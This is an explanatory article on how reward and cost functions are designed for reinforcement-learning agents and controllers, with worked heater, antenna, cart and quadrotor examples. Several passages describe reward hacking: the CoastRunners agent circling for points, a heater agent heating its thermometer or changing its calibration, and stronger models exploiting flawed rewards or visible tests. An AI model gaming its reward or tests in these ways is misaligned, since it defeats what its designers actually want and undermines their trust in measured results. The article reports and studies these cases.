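# Reward-function design as an obstacle to using learning agents in the real world

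## What a reward function is and why it is called the bottleneck

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes a system, acts on it and receives a number after each action. A reward function is the formula that produces this number. Training adjusts the agent to make the total as large as possible, so the formula largely determines what the agent does. In a board game, the formula can be as simple as one point for a win. For a robot, a vehicle or a chemical plant, somebody has to work out the formula, and several researchers regard this step as the bottleneck in bringing learning agents into engineering practice.

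### A heater as an example

An agent that controls the heater in a single room might read the temperature every ten minutes and switch the heater on or off. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. The policy could be "on below 20 °C, otherwise off", or it could be a large neural network that turns sensor readings into switch positions. A trajectory is the sequence of temperatures and switch positions from one run of the controller.

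The engineer wants the room close to 20 °C without wasting electricity. One way to express this is to penalize the controller at every step by the square of the difference between the room's temperature and 20 °C at the end of the step, plus 2 if the heater is on. Suppose the room starts at 17 °C, warms by one degree in each ten-minute step of heating, and otherwise stays at the same temperature. Three steps of heating give penalties of 4 + 2, 1 + 2 and 0 + 2, for a total of 11. Three steps with the heater off give penalties of 9 each, for a total of 27, so the controller does better by heating.

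This formula is a cost function, which is how control engineers usually write their objectives. Reversing its sign gives a reward function. The heating run then receives rewards of −6, −3 and −2, a total of −11, and the idle run receives −27. The agent now picks the largest total instead of the smallest, so its choice is the same, as it would be for any other set of costs. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) therefore treat designing reward functions and designing cost functions as one problem in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Most of what follows applies to both.

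The sum of the rewards over a trajectory is the return. One policy can produce many trajectories, since the weather changes and people open windows, so a policy's score is its expected return, the average over the trajectories it produces. Designers often count later rewards for less. They choose a discount factor, written γ, between 0 and 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward by it:

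$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

With γ below 1, the sum stays finite even if the controller runs forever, which is a major reason for discounting. The choice of γ also affects which policy scores higher. For example, a heater with a hot-water tank could follow either of two policies over three steps, with comfort now counted as positive reward. Policy A warms the room directly and receives rewards of 1, 1 and 1. Policy B fills the tank for two steps and then releases the heat, receiving 0, 0 and 4.

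| Discount factor | Return of policy A | Return of policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 0 + 4 = 4 | B |
| 0.9 | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 | 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 | B |
| 0.5 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | A |

The changeover comes at a discount factor of about 0.77. The room, the heater and the reward at each step are the same in every row, so the discount factor is as much a part of the objective as the reward function is. Its effect also depends on the length of a step. With a factor of 0.5 and ten-minute steps, a reward one hour away counts for one sixty-fourth of its value. If the engineer shortens the step to one minute without changing the factor, the same reward counts for less than one part in a quintillion, and the agent in effect stops planning an hour ahead.

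### The outcome wanted, the reward written and the behaviour learned

People often use "the objective" of a learning system to mean three different things: what the designer wants, what the designer writes down, and what the system does. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from Georgetown University, separate them with the example of a robot that moves a mug. The designer wants the mug in its new place within a reasonable time, with nothing broken. The reward function the designer writes might penalize slowness and putting the mug in the wrong place, and encourage the robot to keep its distance from other objects. The designer can see what the robot actually does only by running it.

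The written reward usually rests on a proxy, a quantity that the designer measures in place of the desired outcome. In the heater example, the proxy is a thermometer reading. If the thermometer hangs directly above the heater, short bursts of heat can keep the air around it at 20 °C with little energy, while people at the far desk sit in 16 °C. An agent that learns to heat in bursts does well by the written reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning high reward through behaviour the designer did not want.

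Some inaccuracies in a reward are harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, does not change which policy is best. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore defines a reward as misspecified if it fails to preserve the ranking that the designer's true objective would give. A reward based on the thermometer above the heater is misspecified because it ranks a cold room with a warm sensor higher than an evenly heated one.

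An agent can also learn the wrong behaviour when the reward is right. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent at the AI company DeepMind that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training, an expert agent visited the spheres in the correct order, and the learner came to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an agent that visited them in the wrong order. The learner kept following and collected negative reward, although it could observe the penalties. A heater agent could go wrong in the same way if its training covered only ordinary working weeks. It might learn to heat by the clock and keep heating an empty building through public holidays, even if the reward function penalised that waste. Adding holidays to the training might help, but rewriting the reward function would not.

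### The reward design problem

If the reward is only a means of producing good behaviour, the designer can judge it by the behaviour it produces. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made this precise. They distinguish the reward that the agent learns from and a separate fitness function that scores the agent's whole history. In engineering the fitness function corresponds to the task metric, the measure by which the designer judges the finished agent. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark paper, writes their idea as follows:

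$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions under consideration, $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that the learning procedure $\mathcal{A}$ produces when it trains in environment $M$ under reward $R$, and $F$ is the task metric. The goal is to choose the reward whose trained policy scores best on the task metric. The formula uses an expectation because training involves chance. In the benchmark paper's example, a robot arm has to lift a cube and hold it for two seconds. The reward adds up terms for reaching, lifting and holding. The metric is the share of attempts that end in a successful hold, so eight successes in ten give 0.8.

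An agent can score higher on a metric when its reward is not the metric itself. Singh and colleagues showed this in a simulated six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rose by one for every time step in which it was not hungry. Water did not directly add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned values to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and let agents learn under each for 75,000 steps. Many of these rewards produced fitter agents than the best reward based on fitness alone, and all of those penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal. The best value was 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, and some rewards that made relief from thirst too attractive produced agents that were seldom thirsty but not very fit.

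An agent with unlimited time and a perfect learning method would work out that drinking makes eating possible, but a limited agent does better with a reward that encourages it to drink. The best reward therefore depends on the learning procedure and the environment as well as the task, and a reward that works for one agent may be a poor choice for another.

The formula also requires a fitness function $F$, which the experimenters defined themselves in the grid world. An engineer without a reliable measure of success cannot tell which reward solves the problem, no matter how many a computer tries.

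### The bottleneck claim

Calling reward design the "bottleneck" can mean anything from a serious obstacle among several to the hardest part of the job. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) opens by calling "the lack of suitable reward functions" one obstacle to applying reinforcement learning in the real world, and proposes learning the reward from a user's feedback. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers particle accelerator control among other subjects, calls the reward function the most critical and most difficult design choice in any application, though it also repeats a list of nine practical challenges that includes delays, hard constraints and scarce data. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more cautious and places reward design alongside the capability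 of the learning algorithm.

Part of the complaint is that researchers pay too little attention to reward design. Knox and colleagues, who reviewed published rewards for self-driving cars, observe that introductory texts give it "scant attention". By their count, the standard textbook on reinforcement learning has four paragraphs on what to do when no performance metric is known. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, notes that there had been relatively few successful deployments on real tasks, and points out that academic researchers usually receive a problem with its actions, observations and reward already fixed, while a business has to construct all three. According to *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), experts still do most of the design work, commonly by trial and error.

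In *The Reward Problem*, an essay from Google DeepMind, Mathewson (2024) separates the problem of optimising a given reward efficiently from the problem of where the reward comes from. Mathewson argues that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if a person must first program a reward for every new task, because the human effort grows with the number of tasks.

### Why real tasks are harder than games

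Much of the field's progress came from games, which have built-in measures of success. Leike and colleagues point out that Atari games have a points counter and that matches in Dota 2 or StarCraft II end with a clear winner. Answering emails or running a business has neither. Mathewson similarly argues that researchers could program rewards because they had also programmed the environments, but "we do not program the world".

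Reward functions take work to design even for games. AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, received a reward of zero at every move until the game ended, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. But human rule sets for Go disagree about a few rare endings, so the developers had to choose one that let a computer score any final position. For the racing game Gran Turismo, Sony's researchers began with a reward for progress around the track. Mathewson recounts that the agent learned to stay behind a fast enough opponent, collecting the progress reward without risking a collision. The researchers then added a reward for overtaking. They could see what was missing because everyone knows what it means to win a race.

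For many practical tasks, the designer does not have that knowledge in explicit form. Leike and colleagues argue that reward functions are hard to design partly because the user understands the objective only implicitly. A person who asks for the mug does not think to mention the vase beside it, but would be sure that something had gone wrong if the robot knocked the vase over. People can often recognise a bad result without being able to list in advance everything that would make it bad. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper, assumes that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent always works from an approximation.

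Errors in an approximate reward may do more harm as optimisation improves. Suppose a designer has ten candidate policies for the heater. For nine of them, the written reward matches their true worth, which is between 5 and 8. The tenth heats the thermometer in bursts and scores 9 on the written reward, but its true worth is 1. With this same reward, a weak search that tries three policies at random misses the bad one seven times in ten and returns a decent controller, while a thorough search that tries all ten returns the bad one every time.

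*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports experiments showing this pattern. The researchers trained agents of varying capability on flawed rewards and tracked the true reward separately. Larger models earned more of the written reward and less of the true one. Longer training raised both at first, but then the true reward fell. Finer control over actions left the written reward roughly constant and lowered the true reward. Some of the declines were sudden, so a designer who tests a weak agent may see nothing wrong and then run into the problem when training a stronger one on the same formula.

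Leike and colleagues had also allowed for the opposite effect, since a more competent agent is better at avoiding unsafe states. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that write software, offers some support for this. Both strong and weak models passed nearly all the tests they could optimise against, but the weaker models did much worse on tests they were not shown. *SpecBench* attributes the difference to the stronger models' better understanding of what the visible tests were for. Even the strongest models scored somewhat lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

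## Choosing a cost function in control engineering

Control engineers had to express their aims as formulas long before anyone tried to use learning agents in engineering. In 1953 Graham and Lathrop, two researchers at a US Air Force centre, complained in *Synthesis of "Optimum" Transient Response* that designers had powerful mathematical techniques but no practical definition of the best response, and that this had "forced empiricism into the design procedures". They were writing about servomechanisms, devices that move something to a commanded position, which are simple enough that a few lines of algebra can show how the choice of formula changes the result.

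### Error criteria for a step response

Suppose an operator commands a motor to turn an antenna to a new angle. Engineers call this sudden change in the command a step. The antenna cannot jump, so for a while there is an error $e(t)$ between the commanded angle and the actual one. In many devices of this kind the error follows the standard second-order equation:

$$\ddot{e} + 2\zeta\omega\,\dot{e} + \omega^2 e = 0$$

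The natural frequency $\omega$ sets how fast the antenna moves, and the damping ratio $\zeta$ sets how quickly its oscillations die out. With no damping, the antenna swings forever. With a damping ratio of 1 or more, it never overshoots the target but takes longer to reach it. For ratios between 0 and 1, the first overshoot, as a fraction of the step, is $e^{-\pi\zeta/\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}$.

An engineer who can adjust the damping needs some way to add up the error over time. One common choice is to integrate its square. For a step of size 1, this gives:

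$$\int_0^\infty e^2\,dt = \frac{1+4\zeta^2}{4\zeta\omega} = \frac{1}{\omega}\left(\frac{1}{4\zeta} + \zeta\right)$$

The term $1/(4\zeta)$ is large when the antenna oscillates for a long time, and the term $\zeta$ is large when the antenna responds slowly. Their sum is smallest at $\zeta = 0.5$, where the antenna overshoots by about 16%.

Another choice is the integral of the absolute error multiplied by the time since the command. The unavoidable large error at the start then adds little to the total, while a persistent oscillation adds much more. Graham and Lathrop found that a damping ratio of about 0.7 minimizes this integral.

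| Criterion | Formula | Preferred damping ratio | Overshoot there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated error | $\int e\,dt$ | 0 | 100%, repeated forever |
| Integrated squared error | $\int e^2\,dt$ | 0.5 | 16% |
| Integrated absolute error | $\int \lvert e\rvert\,dt$ | about 0.7 | about 5% |
| Time-weighted absolute error | $\int t\,\lvert e\rvert\,dt$ | about 0.7 | about 5% |

Each of these designs is optimal for its own criterion. Raising the damping ratio from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the squared error by only about 6% and removes more than two thirds of the overshoot. Many engineers would make that trade, but an optimiser that minimises squared error will return 0.5.

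The plain integrated error is a poor criterion because positive and negative errors cancel. It equals $2\zeta/\omega$, which shrinks towards zero as the damping disappears, so minimising it favours an antenna that never settles. Graham and Lathrop rejected it for this reason. But Caltech's *Other Time Domain Specifications* calls it a natural choice when a process sends its product to a mixing tank, where a batch that is too strong can make up for one that is too weak.

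Graham and Lathrop compared eight criteria and recommended time-weighted absolute error, partly because it selected a damping ratio that engineers already considered the best. It also continued to pick out good designs for more complicated systems, where squared and absolute error did not. They were checking the formula against existing judgement about what a good response looks like, much as a designer today might check a reward against a task metric. They also considered convenience, dropping three other criteria that looked promising but were hard to handle by algebra or on the analogue computers of the time.

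### The linear quadratic regulator

None of these criteria counts the effort that the motor makes. The linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, does. An engineer using it describes the system by a list of numbers $x$, called the state, such as a position and a velocity. The inputs $u$ are the forces or voltages that the controller applies. The controller's task is to bring the state to zero at the least total cost:

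$$J = \int_0^\infty \left(x^\top Q x + u^\top R u\right) dt$$

The matrix $Q$ holds the weights on the state and $R$ the weights on the inputs. Engineers often make both matrices diagonal, so the cost is a weighted sum of squares with one weight for each state variable and each input.

If the system is linear, $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$, and meets some mild conditions, the best controller is $u = -Kx$, which applies an input in proportion to each deviation. The gains are $K = R^{-1}B^\top P$, where the matrix $P$ solves the Riccati equation:

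$$A^\top P + PA - PBR^{-1}B^\top P + Q = 0$$

Standard software solves this with one line of code. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete program of about a dozen lines. Once the engineer has the model and has set $Q$ and $R$, the mathematics determines everything else.

The program's example is the double integrator, a system in which the input directly sets the acceleration. A one-kilogram cart on a frictionless track is one such system. Suppose the engineer gives position a weight of 1, velocity no weight and the pushing force a weight of $r$, so that the cost is $\int (x_1^2 + r u^2)\,dt$. If $P$ has entries $a$ and $c$ on its diagonal and $b$ off it, the Riccati equation reduces to $b^2 = r$, $c^2 = 2rb$ and $a = bc/r$. The gains are $b/r$ on position and $c/r$ on velocity:

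$$K = \left[\; r^{-1/2}, \quad \sqrt{2}\; r^{-1/4} \;\right]$$

For a cart that starts at rest one metre from its target, three values of $r$ give the following results:

| Effort weight $r$ | Gain on position | Gain on velocity | Strongest push | Time to settle within 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.1 N | 9.3 s |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 N | 2.9 s |
| 0.01 | 10 | 4.47 | 10 N | 0.93 s |

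The cart follows the same second-order equation as the antenna, with a natural frequency of $r^{-1/4}$. To make it twice as fast, the engineer has to divide $r$ by 16, which makes the push four times as strong. The damping ratio is 0.71 for every value of $r$. This is higher than the 0.5 that minimizes squared error alone, because a lightly damped cart needs repeated pushes to stop its oscillation and this cost function penalizes them.

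To change the damping, the engineer has to penalise something besides position and effort. A course note from MIT OpenCourseWare solves the same system with a weight on velocity as well. By its formula, with position and effort both weighted 1, a velocity weight of 2 raises the damping ratio to 1 and removes the overshoot, but that value is not obvious from the goal of preventing overshoot.

### How engineers choose the weights

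In their textbook, Gammelli and colleagues call the choice of $Q$ and $R$ a central question in LQR design. They advise using diagonal matrices with larger weights on the states and inputs that matter more, but leave the numbers to the designer's understanding of the system and its goals.

Bryson's rule, named after the control theorist Arthur Bryson, supplies first values. The engineer decides on the largest acceptable value of each state and input and sets each weight to one over its square:

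$$Q_{ii} = \frac{1}{(\text{largest acceptable } x_i)^2}, \qquad R_{jj} = \frac{1}{(\text{largest acceptable } u_j)^2}$$

Suppose the cart may stray up to 0.1 m from its target and the motor should push with at most 2 N. The weights are then 100 and 0.25, and the gain on position is $\sqrt{100/0.25} = 20$ newtons per metre. If the cart is at rest 0.1 m off target, the motor pushes it with 2 N. With this rule, the engineer only has to supply two limits that an engineer is likely to know, rather than decide how many newtons of force should count the same as a metre of error.

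Some engineers use these values as their weights without adjusting them, as *Modeling and Simulation of an Active Car Suspension* (2025) does. Lecture notes from the control group syscop present the rule as one possible starting point, after which the engineer computes a controller, compares simulations with the specification and tries again with other matrices.

The adjustments can be large. In *Implicit Predecessor-Based Region of Attraction Estimation and Robust Invariance Analysis* (2026), researchers designed a controller for a two-wheeled machine that has to balance upright. They started with Bryson's rule, then multiplied the four state weights by 10, 5, 50 and 0.1, and the weight on motor voltage by 250. The last change has the same effect as lowering the largest acceptable voltage from 2.5 V to 0.16 V, although the motor could use up to 2.2 V. The final weights produced a controller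 the researchers liked, but they no longer described acceptable limits.

*Model-Based Trailer-Sway Suppression for Autonomous Passenger Vehicles* (McFadyen, Covarrubias De La Torre and McGovern, 2026) gives a reason for every weight in its cost function. The controller steers a simulated car so that its trailer stops swinging and the car stays in its lane. The cost function puts a weight of 50 on the angle between car and trailer, 20 on the car's heading error, 25 on its distance from the lane centre and 100 on the steering angle. The car's sideways velocity and the turning rates of car and trailer receive no weight, because penalising them would discourage the motion needed for any correction. The paper compares candidate weights by how quickly the trailer settled, how far the car drifted and how much steering the controller used. With the final weights, a trailer that started 5 degrees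 out of line settled in about a second, and the steering angle never exceeded 0.8 degrees.

They explain that the trailer angle has the largest state weight because sway is the failure they most want to prevent. But the angle is in radians and the lane error is in metres, so their weights of 50 and 25 can't be compared directly. A 5-degree trailer angle adds $50 \times 0.087^2 \approx 0.38$ to the cost, the same as a lane error of about 12 cm. If the angle were in degrees, the equivalent weight would be 0.015. The simulations are better evidence for these weights than their ranking by size.

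Other engineers derive the weights from physics or search for them by computer. *FPGA-based LQG controller and hardware-in-the-loop simulator implementation for nanomechanical systems* (2026) derives default state weights from mechanical energy, which gives positions and velocities a common unit, but the user must still choose the effort weight. *An Algebraic Method for Optimizing the State, Control, and Terminal State Weight* (2026) proposes calculating the weights, and cites searches that use genetic algorithms and a "predator-prey" method. Such a search needs a score for comparing the resulting controllers, so someone still has to define good performance. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) points out that the right weights can also depend on facts the engineer does not have, such as the extent of damage to an actuator.

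### Doyle's example of a fragile optimal controller

LQR assumes that sensors measure the whole state. When they do not, engineers can add a Kalman filter, a program that estimates the missing quantities from noisy measurements and a model of the system. The controller then applies the LQR gains to the estimates, a combination called linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control. LQG achieves the lowest possible average cost if the model is correct.

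Engineers also want a controller to keep working when the model is slightly wrong. With LQR, if the whole state is measured and $R$ is diagonal, the system remains stable when any actuator is half as strong as the model assumes, or stronger by any amount. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG has no guaranteed safety margins.

Doyle's proof is an example with two state variables and one sensor:

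$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v$$

Here $w$ is a random disturbance of strength $\sigma$, and $v$ is sensor noise of strength 1. The cost at each moment is $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$. Without control the system is unstable. The optimal controller gain is $f$ on both estimates and the optimal filter gain is $d$ on both states, where

$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}$$

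Now let the real actuator be $m$ times as strong as the model assumes. The system can be stable only if both of these conditions hold:

$$d + f - 4 + 2(m-1)\,df > 0, \qquad 1 + (1-m)\,df > 0$$

If $q = \sigma = 60$, then $f$ and $d$ are both 10, and $df$ is 100. The second condition becomes $m < 1.01$, so an actuator more than 1% stronger than expected makes the system unstable. The first condition becomes $m > 0.92$, so an actuator 8% weaker than expected also makes it unstable. Increasing $q$ and $\sigma$ can make both margins arbitrarily small. Reducing them does not help much, because $df$ never falls below 16, which limits the upward margin to about 6%.

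If both variables are measured, the same cost with $q = 60$ gives the controller $u = -10(x_1 + x_2)$. It keeps the system stable as long as the actuator has more than a fifth of its expected strength, with no upper limit. Both designs use the same cost function, so nobody could have found this difference by reading it.

The LQG cost averages over random disturbances and sensor noise, but it treats the model's equations as exact. It therefore does not penalize a controller that would fail if the actuator were slightly stronger. The engineer wants a system that tolerates small errors in the model, but the cost function does not include that requirement.

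Engineers met the same trouble in realistic designs. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recount two cases from the 1970s. In simulations of moderately rough seas, an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft gave disappointing results and concluded that designers needed "common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify what pure theory produced. Rosenbrock and McMorran had warned in 1971 that LQG theory left out an essential requirement, an adequate margin when the gains in a system change.

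One response was to test for robustness after the optimisation. Doyle concluded that LQG designers had to check the margins of each design, as users of older methods already did. Researchers later developed tests for systems with many inputs, in which several small errors can occur together. Another response was to put robustness into the objective. In 1981 George Zames introduced what became known as H-infinity control, in which the designer minimises the largest factor by which the system can amplify a disturbance at any frequency, rather than an average cost. Keeping that factor small also limits the harm from model errors, since an error acts like an extra disturbance that the system feeds back to itself. The engineer still has to specify how large the errors might be and at which frequencies.

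*The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) notes that some systems are fragile under any controller, so changing the objective cannot fix them. The paper derives a lower limit on the performance gap between the best controller and one learned by any algorithm from a fixed set of recorded data. It applies this limit to classic fragile systems, including variants of Doyle's example, and finds cases in which an algorithm would need a great deal of data. In these cases, a small error in the estimated model causes a large loss of performance.

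### Quadratic rewards for a learning agent

Many reinforcement learning researchers adopted the negative of the quadratic cost as their reward. Engel and Babuška (2014) questioned this habit in *On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control*. LQR uses squares mainly because they give an exact solution for linear systems. A learning agent finds its solution numerically, so this reason does not apply.

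The researchers tested the quadratic reward on a one-joint robot arm that had to lift a weight from hanging straight down to horizontal and hold it there. At each 0.02-second step, the agent lost 5 times the squared angle error and 0.1 times the squared angular velocity. The reward did not penalize effort, because the motor has to keep pushing to hold the arm up, and a penalty would have encouraged the agent to let it sag. The agent practised for 200 two-second trials, and they repeated the experiment 50 times for each reward.

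The agent learned to bring the arm quickly close to the target, but then left it about 0.14 radians (8 degrees) off on average. The average error fell to about 0.05 radians when absolute values replaced squares. It rose to 0.25 radians with square roots, and learning became unstable for reasons the researchers could not explain.

An agent might tolerate the error because its quadratic penalty is small compared with the penalty at the start. The arm begins 1.57 radians from its target, where the penalty is $5 \times 1.57^2 \approx 12.3$ per step. At an error of 0.14 radians, the penalty is about 0.1 per step, so 100 steps at that error, a whole trial, add up to less than one step at the starting position. With absolute values, a step at the starting position is penalized only about 11 times as much as a step at the final error. Engel and Babuška found that the first ten or so steps accounted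 for over 90% of the total penalty under the quadratic reward and about 60% under the absolute one. Stopping a little short also reduced the velocity penalty.

Discounting in reinforcement learning makes the problem worse. LQR sums the cost over infinite time without discounting, so a permanent error eventually outweighs any initial reduction in cost. With a discount factor of 0.97, a permanent error adds only as much cost as about 33 undiscounted steps of the same error. A quadratic cost that rules out a lasting error in LQR can therefore permit one in reinforcement learning.

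Performance did rise faster with the quadratic reward, taking 20 seconds of practice by the researchers' measure, compared with 60 with absolute values, but both took about 140 seconds to level off. Lowering the velocity weight might have reduced the final error, but too low a weight slowed learning. The experiment shows that the shape of the penalty deserves as much thought as the weights, but it covers only one simple arm and one learning algorithm, so it does not establish that absolute values are better in general.

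### How the cost affects computation and data

A cost function also affects how hard it is to find a controller that works at all. Westenbroek, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Computational Consequences of Cost Function Design in Nonlinear Optimal Control*, studied costs of the form

$$\|h(x)\|^2 + \epsilon\,\|u\|^2$$

The designer first decides which quantities $h(x)$, called the outputs, to penalise, and then sets the effort weight $\epsilon$. Researchers have analysed controllers that plan over a fixed period, carry out the beginning of the plan and then plan again. They asked how far ahead such a controller must plan to keep the system stable. Longer periods require more computation.

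How far ahead the controller must plan depends on what the rest of the system does while the controller holds the outputs at zero. If the rest settles on its own, engineers call the system minimum-phase, and the designer can make the necessary planning period as short as desired by lowering the weight on control effort. Driving the outputs straight to zero is a good strategy in such a system, and a controller can find it even with a short planning period.

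If the rest of the system drifts away instead, a low effort weight does harm. Westenbroek and colleagues give this example:

$$\dot{\xi} = -2\xi + \eta + u, \qquad \dot{\eta} = -10\xi + \eta$$

With no controller, both $\xi$ and $\eta$ return to zero. Suppose the cost function penalises $\xi$ but not $\eta$, and gives control effort little weight. A controller with a short planning period pushes $\xi$ to zero and holds it there. The second equation then becomes $\dot{\eta} = \eta$, so $\eta$ doubles about every 0.7 seconds. For any fixed planning period, a low enough effort weight makes this stable system unstable. The researchers proved that some systems that are unstable without control have a minimum planning period that no effort weight can shorten.

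These results assume perfect planning in continuous time and certain restrictions on the system. To test whether the pattern extends to learning, the researchers used soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train agents on a simulated arm connected to its motor by a spring. The task was to balance the arm upright. One cost function penalised the angle of the arm, and another penalised the angle of the motor. Both angles are zero when the arm is upright and still, so either cost function seems a reasonable way to specify the task.

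When the cost penalised the arm's angle and gave effort a low weight, the agent quickly learned to balance the arm, but it struggled when the effort weight was high. When the cost penalised the motor's angle instead, the agent struggled at every effort weight the researchers tried, even after 300,000 samples. The simulated arm had no friction, and adding friction would have made the motor's angle a minimum-phase output as well.

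## Deciding what to measure

Before setting any weights, a designer has to choose what to measure, for example the angle of an arm or the angle of its motor. This means deciding which outcomes count and finding a way to measure each one, such as a thermometer, a current sensor, a timer or a set of software tests.

The room heater illustrates three errors in this choice. The thermometer above the heater was a poor proxy even though it read correctly. A reward that counts warmth and electricity but ignores switching leaves out an attribute, so the agent may wear out the relay. An agent that can change the thermometer's calibration can influence the measurement, and it might learn to add three degrees to every reading. Moving the thermometer would fix only the first problem. The second requires adding a term for switching to the reward, and the third requires keeping the agent from changing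 the calibration.

### A proxy that separates from the outcome

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained on those points. They had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, so they had included the game in an internal benchmark.

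The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared some time after a boat hit them. It drove in a large circle, timed to hit the targets just as they reappeared. Along the way it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than a boat could score by completing the course normally.

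The game counted the points correctly. People who were trying to win hit targets as they went around the course, because the targets lay along the route. An agent trained only on points was not rewarded for getting around the course. Rewarding progress would have removed the incentive to circle, but progress is also a proxy for winning. Sony's Gran Turismo agent, trained on progress, stayed behind its opponents instead of overtaking them.

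A simple formula shows why a proxy can look good and still fail. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a theoretical paper, writes a flawed reward as a mixture:

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

Here $q$ is how acceptable a result is, $s$ is a worthless feature that the reward also counts, and $\alpha$ is the share of the reward's weight that goes to $q$. Suppose $q$ and $s$ both run from 0 to 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.8. A good result with $q = 0.9$ and $s = 0$ gets a reward of 0.72. A worse one with $q = 0.7$ and $s = 1$ gets 0.76, so optimising the reward favours the worse result. With these weights, a drop in $q$ still raises the reward if $s$ rises by more than four times as much. As with the ten heater policies, the harm depends on whether the search finds such results.

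### An attribute left out

A quadrotor is a small aircraft with four propellers. Its low-level controller receives the pilot's commands for how fast to roll, pitch and yaw, and sets the power of each motor hundreds of times a second. An obvious quantity to measure is the tracking error, the difference between the commanded and actual rotation, but it does not include heat and wear in the motors.

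In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues trained agents in simulation with a reward based only on tracking error. The agents followed commands well, but their motor signals swung rapidly up and down. The same behaviour appeared in a toy problem with no complicated physics. The agent was given the gap between a number and its target, and could close it exactly by choosing an action equal to the gap. Instead, agents tended to push hard one way and then the other, oscillating around the target.

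The researchers then added two penalties on the policy $\pi$ during training. With $J$ as the usual training objective, the new one was:

$$J - \lambda_T\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\| - \lambda_S\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar{s}_t)\|$$

The first penalty discourages different actions at successive steps. The second discourages different actions in the current situation $s_t$ and in $\bar{s}_t$, which is $s_t$ with a little noise added. In simulation, agents trained this way tracked commands about as well as before and used less than 20% of the peak motor power. The method, called CAPS, encourages smoothness through the training procedure and leaves the reward unchanged.

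An earlier system, Neuroflight, used a reward with five terms, one of which encouraged smoothness by penalising sudden changes in the motor signals. Its agents flew smoothly in simulation, but on the real aircraft the best one still produced oscillations that peaked at about 330 Hz, and its motors overheated so much that testers had to limit its flights. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) kept tracking, smoothness and thrust as aims but changed how the reward combined them. The result, called RE+AL, produced much weaker oscillations, which peaked at about 130 Hz.

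| Controller in real flight | Where smoothness enters | Mean tracking error (degrees per second) | Mean motor current (amps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | Tuned by a standard method | 5.01 | 8.07 |
| Neuroflight | Reward | 5.19 | 22.87 |
| RE+AL | Reward, with terms combined differently | 4.20 | 5.86 |
| CAPS | Training procedure | 9.28 | 4.86 |

By tracking error alone, Neuroflight is about as good as the conventional controller, but it draws nearly three times the current. RE+AL cut the current by about three quarters and tracked slightly better. The new reward does not account for all of the improvement, because Mysore and colleagues also trained the agents on more realistic commands and gave them their previous motor signals as an input. An agent that cannot observe its last action has trouble learning to keep the next one close to it.

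CAPS used even less current, but its tracking error was nearly twice that of the conventional controller. The researchers considered this error acceptable for flight. They also had to add a reward for a minimum thrust before the aircraft could fly stably, because the simulation did not fully capture its dynamics.

An attribute missing from the reward function may have no visible effect during training. In *A Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach To Maneuver A Quadrotor* (2021), agents trained without a penalty on rapid rotor changes kept the quadrotor stable for the length of a training episode. In longer tests, the rapid changes eventually made it unstable.

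Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that oscillation still hinders learned controllers on physical robots. Their method penalises only differences between successive actions, and increases the penalty gradually so that the agent can learn the task first. It substantially reduced oscillation in simulation and on real hardware without making the agent worse at its task.

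### A measurement the agent can influence

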